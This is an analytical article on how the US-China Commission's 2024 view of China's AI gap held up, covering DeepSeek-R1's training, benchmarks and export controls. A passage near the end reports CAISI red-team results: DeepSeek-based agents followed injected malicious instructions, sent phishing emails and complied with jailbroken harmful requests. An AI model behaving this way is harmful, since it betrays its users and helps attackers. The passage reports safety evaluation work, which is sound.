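# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 assessment of China's gap in frontier AI, and how it held up

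## What the Commission said in November 2024

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) said in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* that the United States led China in artificial intelligence models and that China was working hard to catch up. Congress created the bipartisan commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, report on them every year, and recommend laws. The Commission is part of the legislative branch and does not make policy.

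The Commission's 2024 assessment described China's position that year. The common summary, that China was behind but closing the gap despite export controls, adds a trend that the Commission did not give for AI models and makes its view of the controls sound less favorable than it was.

The Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November. All 12 commissioners voted for it, according to the letter to Congress that opens the executive summary, and its contents were current as of 11 October. AI takes up about twenty-six pages of Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

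The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and repeated that definition in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open models. Axios reported in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that commissioners were still pressing for the program in February 2025.

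### Terms, and the export controls in force

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. The score gap is the difference between the best US and the best Chinese score on the same benchmark at the same date. The lag is the time it takes a Chinese model to match a level that a US model has reached. If a US model reaches some level in March and a Chinese model matches it the following January, the lag is ten months. As the leading models approach a benchmark's maximum score, the score gap shrinks even if the lag stays the same. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, has compared US and Chinese models in this way since 2025.

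An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Commission used the looser term "open source". Reasoning models and distillation hardly mattered to its assessment but became very important soon afterwards. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

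US export controls target compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of the most capable AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the machines for making advanced chips. A year later it extended the rules to the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The rules also covered Chinese companies operating abroad. The department had already put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in May 2019, and US suppliers had needed a licence to sell to it since then.

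### Chips

The Commission divided AI competition into chips, compute and cloud services, models, and data, and judged the United States ahead in most of them. The United States shared the lead in chips with its partners. Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them. The Commission adopted an August 2024 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies were about five years behind in the volume production of leading-edge logic chips.

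The Commission gave export controls part of the credit. It wrote that US and allied controls had "undercut China's ability to access high-end chips" and its ability to make them at home. But it thought the controls had also spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster and spend more. One estimate it cited put state-led investment since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and a national fund had just raised another $47.5 billion.

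The main product of that effort was Huawei's Ascend line. A Huawei executive claimed that the Ascend 910B reached up to 80 percent of the A100's performance in training large language models, and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the chip's real improvement over its predecessor was smaller than advertised, and that Huawei had cut the number of active cores, probably because of manufacturing defects or limited factory capacity. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so even by Huawei's account its chip was roughly level with a four-year-old product. Huawei's software was also behind. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Chinese programmers complained of bugs in Huawei's substitute.

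The Commission saw low yield, the share of chips that come off the production line in working order, as China's biggest obstacle. Chinese manufacturers were making advanced chips on older equipment, which spoils many of them and raises the cost of the rest. The Commission therefore judged that China, acting on its own and with current technology, was "not likely to catch up at scale" on high-end AI chips. It also said that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that commercial customers want. If so, controls could hold back Chinese AI companies for years and still leave the Chinese military with enough chips.

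### Compute and cloud

American companies also had far more compute. OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, a scale that the China analysts Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer called "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. Beijing aimed to raise the country's total computing power from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). Its industry ministry claimed that China ranked second in the world in computing power, but gave no figure for the United States. The Commission expected export controls to help preserve the American lead, because the newest chips allow much larger and faster systems.

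The Commission saw cloud computing as the weak point in the export controls. A Chinese company that rents time on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre imports nothing, so the rules may not apply. In one recent case the Commission cited, iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the US government had blacklisted in 2019, was renting A100s. It also cited an August 2024 Reuters report that Chinese state-linked organisations were using restricted chips through cloud services from Amazon and other companies, and a Wall Street Journal report that a company in Australia had set up an H100 service partly for Chinese clients.

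The US government had partial remedies. It could stop US cloud providers from knowingly supporting certain security threats, it pressed individual companies case by case, and it had proposed that providers identify foreign customers who train large models. No law gave it the general authority over cloud access that it had over exports. The Commission's position in 2024 was therefore that export controls worked on hardware, but that Chinese companies had a known way around them through cloud services.

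### Models

The Commission stated its key finding on models in one sentence, writing that the "United States currently leads the world in developing robust AI models" and that China was pursuing numerous efforts of its own, some led by the government and some "ostensibly private". The sentence does not specify how large the US lead was or how fast it was changing.

The body of the chapter has a little more. Most experts believed the United States was ahead, the Commission reported, while conceding that assessing AI models "is an art, not a science". Its oldest evidence was from early 2023, when the search company Baidu launched its chatbot ERNIE Bot with a prerecorded demonstration and both ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen wrote worse computer code than ChatGPT. Three pieces of evidence from 2024 carry most of the weight:

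- In February, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI.
- In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put Chinese companies at least two years behind.
- In June, analysts judged that by some metrics ERNIE Bot and GLM-4, a model from the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI, had reached a level similar to OpenAI's GPT-4.

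OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if the analysts were right, the lag on those metrics was about 15 months. That fits reasonably well with the engineers' estimate. The three estimates don't establish that the gap shrank from two years in April to 15 months in June, because they came from different people judging different things, and those from the engineers and Tsai were minimums. The analysts also warned that the American side of the comparison was still advancing, with stronger models on the way.

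The Commission also reported that China had about 50 companies developing AI models in June 2024, and 40 percent of the world's large language models as of September 2023, against 50 percent for the United States. These counts are weak evidence of quality. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, thought there were "too many" Chinese models and that they wasted computing power.

This evidence has gaps that look large in hindsight. It covers mainly the Chinese developers Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. It omits DeepSeek, whose R1 model was the first hard test of the assessment two months later. It also omits reasoning models, although OpenAI had released an early version of its first one, o1, on 12 September 2024, a month before the report's cut-off date. The chapter has plain errors as well. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely took slips such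 as "ChatGPT-3", the name of a product that never existed, as signs that the authors were a bit out of their depth. The verdict that the United States led does not depend on such details, since it rested on outside experts and press reports, but the errors are a reason to be careful with the chapter's technical passages.

The Commission made two further judgements that bear on how fast China might catch up, one of which concerned open models. It drew twice on a February 2024 New York Times report that Chinese companies were relying almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States. A company that keeps its model closed can cut customers off, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it ended access from China, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot take them back. At a conference in Shanghai that month, a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies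 called open-source technology a key reason for China's rapid progress. Their statements are decent evidence that open models helped, but the Commission had only one newspaper article to support the much stronger claim that Chinese companies relied "almost entirely" on US systems.

The Commission also judged that censorship might hold Chinese models back. China's internet regulator required companies to submit their models to a security review. They had to test whether a model gave "safe" answers to between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, and to submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 more that it would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, expected such restrictions to limit what chatbots could do. This is plausible, particularly for questions about politics and history, but the Commission gave no measurement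 of the effect. It is also not obvious why refusing to discuss the Party should make a model worse at mathematics or code.

### Data and people

The Commission said China and the United States each had advantages in data, and did not say which was ahead overall. China had more data, because its big technology companies see more of what their users do, online and off, and its surveillance network supplies images that have helped its facial-recognition companies. American companies had better-quality data, because US businesses had invested more in software and digital records, and more varied data, because their users live all over the world. The Chinese government was trying to make more use of its data. It set up a National Data Administration in 2023, and 48 state-supervised exchanges were trading data by the time of the report.

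The clearest trend in the AI pages is in where researchers work. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 65 percent of the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2019 and less than 3 percent in China; in 2022 the figures were 57 and 12 percent. Among the top 20 percent, the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. The Commission had no comparable data for models, with one organisation measuring the same thing at two dates.

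### Where "quickly closing" came from

The trade publication InformationWeek attributed to the report the view that the gap in leading models is "quickly closing", but Chapter 3 does not contain that phrase. The Commission did write that China was "closing the gap" in research and development spending, where the United States spent $806 billion in 2021 and China $667.6 billion. It also wrote of "some strides in closing the gap" on AI chips and said that China "seeks to close the gap" in compute, but it used no such language about models. In the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), delivered on the day of the report's release, Cleveland went no further than saying that China "is accelerating efforts" in AI and other technologies.

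The phrase comes from press coverage, but the idea predates the report. In August 2024, ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* said that Chinese language models were closing the performance gap, and called US export controls counterproductive and of limited success. That year the New York Times also ran an article headlined "China is Closing the A.I. Gap with the United States", which is cited in *Artificial Intelligence* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank. Some outlets blurred the Commission's point, but The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* stayed close to the Commission's own sentence about models. The popular summary of the Commission's assessment is much closer to what ITIF had written three months earlier.

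### Claims that can be checked

The Commission attached no probability, deadline or metric to any of its judgements about AI. This makes them hard to refute and easy to call vindicated, because the result can depend on which benchmark is used and whether one looks at the gap in scores or the lag in time. They can still be turned into claims specific enough to test. The table includes the claim of a narrowing gap because so many people have credited the Commission with it.

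| Claim | What the Commission wrote | Main evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The United States leads in models | Stated outright, as of 2024 | Expert opinion and press interviews |
| (b) The gap is narrowing | Not stated for models | None for models over time; research talent, 2019 to 2022 |
| (c) The lag is one to two years | Reported as other people's estimates, both minimums | Engineers in February 2024; Joe Tsai in April 2024 |
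| (d) Export controls hinder China without stopping it | Stated for chips and compute, with cloud rental as a way around | Huawei's production problems; cases of rented Nvidia chips |
| (e) Chinese models depend on US open models | Stated for China's "early gains" | New York Times, February 2024; technologists in Shanghai, July 2024 |
| (f) Censorship may limit Chinese models | Stated as a risk | The regulator's testing rules; Xu Chenggang's opinion |

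## DeepSeek-R1 and the first test of the assessment, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, two months after the Commission published its report, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The report had not mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou. Investors around the world dumped technology stocks, worried that cheaper systems could threaten the dominance of companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. R1 was an open-weight model, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained it. OpenAI had not published comparable details about o1.

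### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

This design is called a mixture of experts. Layers of the network contain many small sub-networks, called experts. A router scores each expert against the incoming token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, while some shared experts process every token. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so it needs much less computation to train and run than a conventional model of the same size. However, the router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small bias to each expert's score, lowering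 the bias when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers had usually taught models to reason by first showing them worked examples. In an experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek skipped that step and trained the base model directly with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. It called the result R1-Zero.

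The problems had answers that a computer could check. For a mathematics question, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a program compared it with the known solution. For a programming question, the code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for writing its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. It avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model in long training tends to exploit the judge's flaws.

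An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turned these rewards into changes in the model. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far the probabilities can usefully move in one update and penalizes the model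 for drifting too far from a reference copy. Older methods train a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate the reward an answer should get. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model's answers also got much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it went back over its own steps. The reinforcement learning stage included no examples of this behavior, though the base model had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning from the web.

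R1-Zero was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed languages in one answer. DeepSeek made R1 by starting again from the V3 base model and training it in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, many of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero.
2. Reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This cost a little performance.
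3. Fine-tuning the base model afresh on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, generated mostly by the model from stage 2, and about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The scores below come from its paper. All are percentages except the Codeforces score, which is a rating like those used in chess.

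| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics, where the 0.6-point difference on the 15-question AIME amounts to a small fraction of one question. They were also close in competitive programming, where both ranked above about 96% of human competitors. But o1 had a real lead on GPQA Diamond and bigger leads on Aider, a test of editing code (61.7% against 53.3%), and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (47.0% against 30.1%). R1 did best where a computer can check the answers, as one would expect from its training.

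These were DeepSeek's own tests, and the o1 figures were OpenAI's, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. CAISI did not publish its tests of DeepSeek models until later in 2025. DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with test questions, including about six million in mathematics, but conceded that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 might be contaminated. Some early outside evidence also favoured R1. On 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. I would not put much weight on a benchmark lead of a point or two for either model, but the claim that R1 roughly matched o1 looks sound.

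R1's score on a Chinese version of SimpleQA bears on the Commission's worry about censorship. R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek blamed safety training, which had made R1 refuse some questions, and said that R1 could otherwise have scored above 70%. It did not say how many of the refused questions were political. So safety training measurably lowered R1's score on factual questions, with no visible effect on its mathematics.

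### How far behind was it?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1. The December version of o1 came out 34 days before R1. On AIME and MATH-500, where R1 equalled or slightly passed the December scores, the lag was about five weeks. On Codeforces, R1 comfortably passed the o1 score dated 12 September (1843) but not quite the December one. On GPQA Diamond, R1 had not reached even the September score of 77.3%, so the lag there was more than four months and had not yet closed.

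In mathematics, at least, this lag was far shorter than any of the estimates the Commission had reported, which ranged from about one year to two. It was the first decent evidence that the gap was narrowing. But reasoning models were new, and OpenAI had had little time to build a lead in them. Catching up quickly on a new and cheap technique doesn't show that China would be equally quick where progress depended on years of accumulated work or very large computing systems.

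Release dates are also an imperfect guide to which models companies have. DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning before it published the V3 report in December 2024, so it had some version of R1 weeks before the public did. OpenAI was also further ahead than its products suggested, having announced o3, the successor to o1, that same month. DeepSeek's comparison did not include o3, which was not yet on sale.

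The Commission's claim that the United States led in models therefore held up, though the lead was smaller than many people had assumed. An American company had developed the first reasoning model of this kind, still had better scores on several tests, and had already announced its next model.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors came from the V3 report. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. The main training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text that V3 could handle took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000.

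This price covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. As a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and what the company paid to buy and house its chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cited outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

The $5.6 million also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek disclosed that cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1. Together, the two figures total about $5.9 million. The second figure also covers only the work that succeeded. The paper describes two other approaches that the researchers tried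 and gave up, and the published breakdown has no entry for them.

Many reports compared these numbers with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* noted that Altman gave no detailed figures, so there is no way to tell whether the two companies were counting the same things. Hardware is a more useful comparison. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips over 56 days, using about an eighth as many chips as Meta had used for the largest version of Llama 3. DeepSeek was efficient, but the total cost of building a model in o1's class was more than $6 million.

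### Chips and borrowed models

DeepSeek reported training both V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, which the export controls did not cover until October 2023. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before they were restricted. The Decoder also reported that US officials had earlier suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorisation. In the 2025 disclosure, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, and said it had used them for early experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek did not say in the paper when it had acquired the A100s, which the controls had covered from the start.

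If DeepSeek's account is right, the company already had its chips when the rules were tightened in October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence of whether the tighter rules worked. It is better evidence that the first version of the rules had left a gap, and that a year was long enough for a capable company to use it. R1 also supports half of the Commission's view that the controls would hinder China without stopping it, since they plainly had not stopped DeepSeek. It is harder to say whether they had hindered it, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited H100s. DeepSeek did put a lot of engineering into keeping its chips busy while they exchanged data, and into calculating with 8-bit numbers, which saved time and memory.

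The Commission's claim that Chinese companies relied on American open models fared worse. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, using an architecture it had developed over earlier models, rather than building on an American model such as Llama. It also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, two based on Meta's Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen, so a Chinese model was used to improve an American one. DeepSeek still owed a good deal to American research, including the basic Transformer design and OpenAI's demonstration with o1 that longer reasoning improved results. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs, which DeepSeek denied. One company cannot show how dependent the rest of China's AI industry was, but the Commission's "almost entirely" was too strong.

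### First reactions in Washington

The Commission had an early chance to reconsider on 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after R1's release, when it heard testimony on China's industrial policy (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Hearing on Made in China 2025*, 2025). Commissioner Michael Kuiken reminded the witnesses that the Commission's top recommendation had been a Manhattan Project for AGI, and asked how to think about it now that DeepSeek had done so much with "limited compute". He did not really get an answer. David Lin of SCSP talked about the advantage of reaching AGI first, and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology talked about the importance of adopting the technology widely and trying other routes to it.

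Lin said more in his written statement. He thought DeepSeek had shown that better methods could bring breakthrough performance at lower computing cost, but warned that many questions about the company remained open. He was also struck that the company had been fairly obscure, with no direct link to the government or to China's large AI developers. SCSP rated AI as contested between the two countries, whereas the Commission had found a US lead.

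People drew two opposite lessons from R1 about export controls. One was that the controls were failing, because denying Chinese engineers the best chips achieved little if they could get this far with weaker ones. Of the witnesses on the panel, Emily de La Bruyère of the consultancy Horizon Advisory came closest to saying this. Speaking about technology in general rather than R1, she argued that restrictions could slow China and raise its costs but would never prevent it from developing technology.

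The other reading was that DeepSeek had been efficient because it had to be, and that the shortage of chips would hurt more later. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, made this case most fully, but conceded the best point on the other side, that engineering like DeepSeek's could undermine the chip controls. She thought it was too soon to judge the controls, because Chinese companies were still using American chips that they had bought legally, stockpiled or smuggled. She expected the controls to "bite more significantly" once the legal stockpiles ran out, probably in a few years. She considered the controls on chipmaking machines more effective than those on chips, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had imposed their own. Like the Commission, she doubted that the controls would do much to slow the Chinese military.

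The second reading seems stronger to me, although in February 2025 it was mostly a forecast. Compute still mattered, because American companies could read the same paper and apply the same methods on far more chips. DeepSeek's own experiments support this reading. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for one trained on R1's outputs, and the researchers concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need chips. Dohmen's forecast assumed that more compute would keep producing better models and that Chinese companies could not replace their stockpiles with domestic or smuggled chips as fast as demand grew.

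## Comparisons of US and Chinese models during 2025

R1 was a single model, and most of its published scores came from DeepSeek itself. During 2025 several organisations compared many models from both countries. By December their findings ranged from a tie to a Chinese lag of about eight months, largely because they measured different things.

### Score gaps and lags

In a hypothetical example, the best US score on a benchmark rises by 2 points a month, from 60 to 72 over six months, and the best Chinese score at the end is 66. The score gap is 6 points. US models reached 66 three months earlier, so the lag is three months.

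Now suppose that models have nearly solved the benchmark. The best US score rises from 95 to 96 in six months, and a Chinese model then reaches 95. The score gap is only 1 point, but the lag is six months, because a US model already had 95 at the start. China looks much closer by score on the nearly solved benchmark, although its lag is twice as long.

The score gap matters more to someone choosing a model today, who may not notice a difference of 1 point, while the lag matters more to a government that wants to know how much time its lead provides.

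### Benchmarks and user votes in 2024

The best-known score gaps between US and Chinese models come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table shows the US lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 17.5 | 0.3 |
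| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

These changes are too large to be noise, and Chinese models clearly improved a lot in 2024. But Stanford HAI counted MMLU and HumanEval among the benchmarks that models had saturated, so the small gaps that remain on them are like the 1-point gap in the invented example. The gap closed least on MMMU, a newer and harder benchmark.

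A Chinese model could look much further behind on harder tasks than on MMLU. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of 2024, when the gap between US and Chinese models on MMLU was almost zero. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, gave V3 six AI research tasks with eight hours for each. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), V3 did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released nearly ten months before V3, in March 2024, and substantially worse than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, in June.

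The gap on Chatbot Arena, which scores models by user votes, also narrowed. In February 2025 the top US model had 1,385 points and the top Chinese model 1,362, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 23-point lead means the US model should win about 53% of direct comparisons. The best closed and best open-weight models also scored 1,385 and 1,362 that month, a difference of 1.7%. In January 2024 closed models had led open ones by 8%, or roughly 90 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. That earlier gap doesn't measure China's position, because some of the best open-weight models then were American or French.

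Stanford HAI found that the difference between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. Some of the narrowing between the United States and China was therefore part of a wider convergence among developers.

Two year-end measurements can't show exactly when the benchmark gaps closed. Some of the narrowing may have come from V3, which appeared after the Commission's report. But Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September, before the Commission's cut-off date of 11 October. Much of the change had probably happened by then, and the February and April 2024 estimates the Commission relied on were already out of date.

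### Epoch AI's estimate of the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the gap between US and Chinese models as a length of time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Such an index is harder to saturate than a single test because the difficult benchmarks still separate the best models after they have all solved the easy ones.

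Epoch AI measured China's lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model released by then and counting the time since the best US model was last no better than it. It treated models within one point of each other as equal. It also dropped the first model from each country because those models were probably not at the true frontier.

The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier during those years was American. The 14-month figure dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It is very close to the 15 months that the Commission's cited analysts implied, and it fits the engineers' estimate of "at least a year" much better than Joe Tsai's estimate of "at least two". The Commission's evidence on the lag was therefore reasonable for the first half of 2024 but was soon out of date.

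The gap widened in the second half of 2025, a reversal that the average does not show. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 on the index in July, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2 came out between September and December, and none scored noticeably higher than the July model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November, increasing the gap from about 2 points to almost 9. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the July gap is doubtful but the November one is not.

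By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a similar lag of six to ten months for leading open-weight models during most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. Epoch AI's shorter average of three months compares the best open-weight models from any country with the best models overall, so it is not an estimate for China.

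### A tie for first place

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* that on 4 December 2025 the best models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with those from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up or even pulled ahead. But Epoch AI's method puts Chinese models about eight months behind American ones at almost the same date.

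The rankings of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b help explain the conflict. On Chatbot Arena, 22 Chinese open-weight models beat it, but only three of those also beat it on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten evaluations. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which had the most Arena points of any open-weight model, scored 56 on that index, while gpt-oss-120b scored 59. Arena votes often concern everyday questions that any leading model can handle, so they are good evidence that Chinese chatbots were pleasant and useful but much weaker evidence of how well they handled difficult programming or research.

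Meinhardt and colleagues also warned that developers can game leaderboards and that many benchmark scores come from the developers themselves. Researchers at SPAR (2026), an AI safety research program, found that developers' own scores were on average 5 points higher than independent ones, and that this gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese companies.

The blogger gleech has suggested that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks. If so, an independent tester who reruns an old benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer, and will need new questions to detect the weakness.

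### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The most detailed comparison came from the US government's CAISI, which published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the 19 benchmarks used, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and CAISI also tested security and censorship.

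The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the largest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. This percentage is relative, so a model that solves 60 tasks has solved 20% more than one that solves 50.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December, also includes scores for most of these models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The US column has the higher of the scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4.

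| Benchmark | What it tests | Best US | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
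| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek's V3.1 was about 1 point behind on general knowledge, 12 behind on fixing software and more than 30 behind on Cybench, a hacking test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which is a fair description of its hacking results but wrong about its general knowledge. A comparison using only general knowledge tests like MMLU would have missed most of the US lead.

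CAISI also challenged the belief that DeepSeek was cheap. It found that one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. This is a sensible comparison, but it covers only one pair of models at 2025 prices.

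The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI gave malicious instructions to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, to try to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow these instructions. In one set of simulated attacks, V3.1 sent phishing emails 48% of the time and the leading US model never did, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

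### Objections to the evaluation

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with the usual refusals removed, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His work gives him a stake in the argument, but some of his criticisms deserve an answer.

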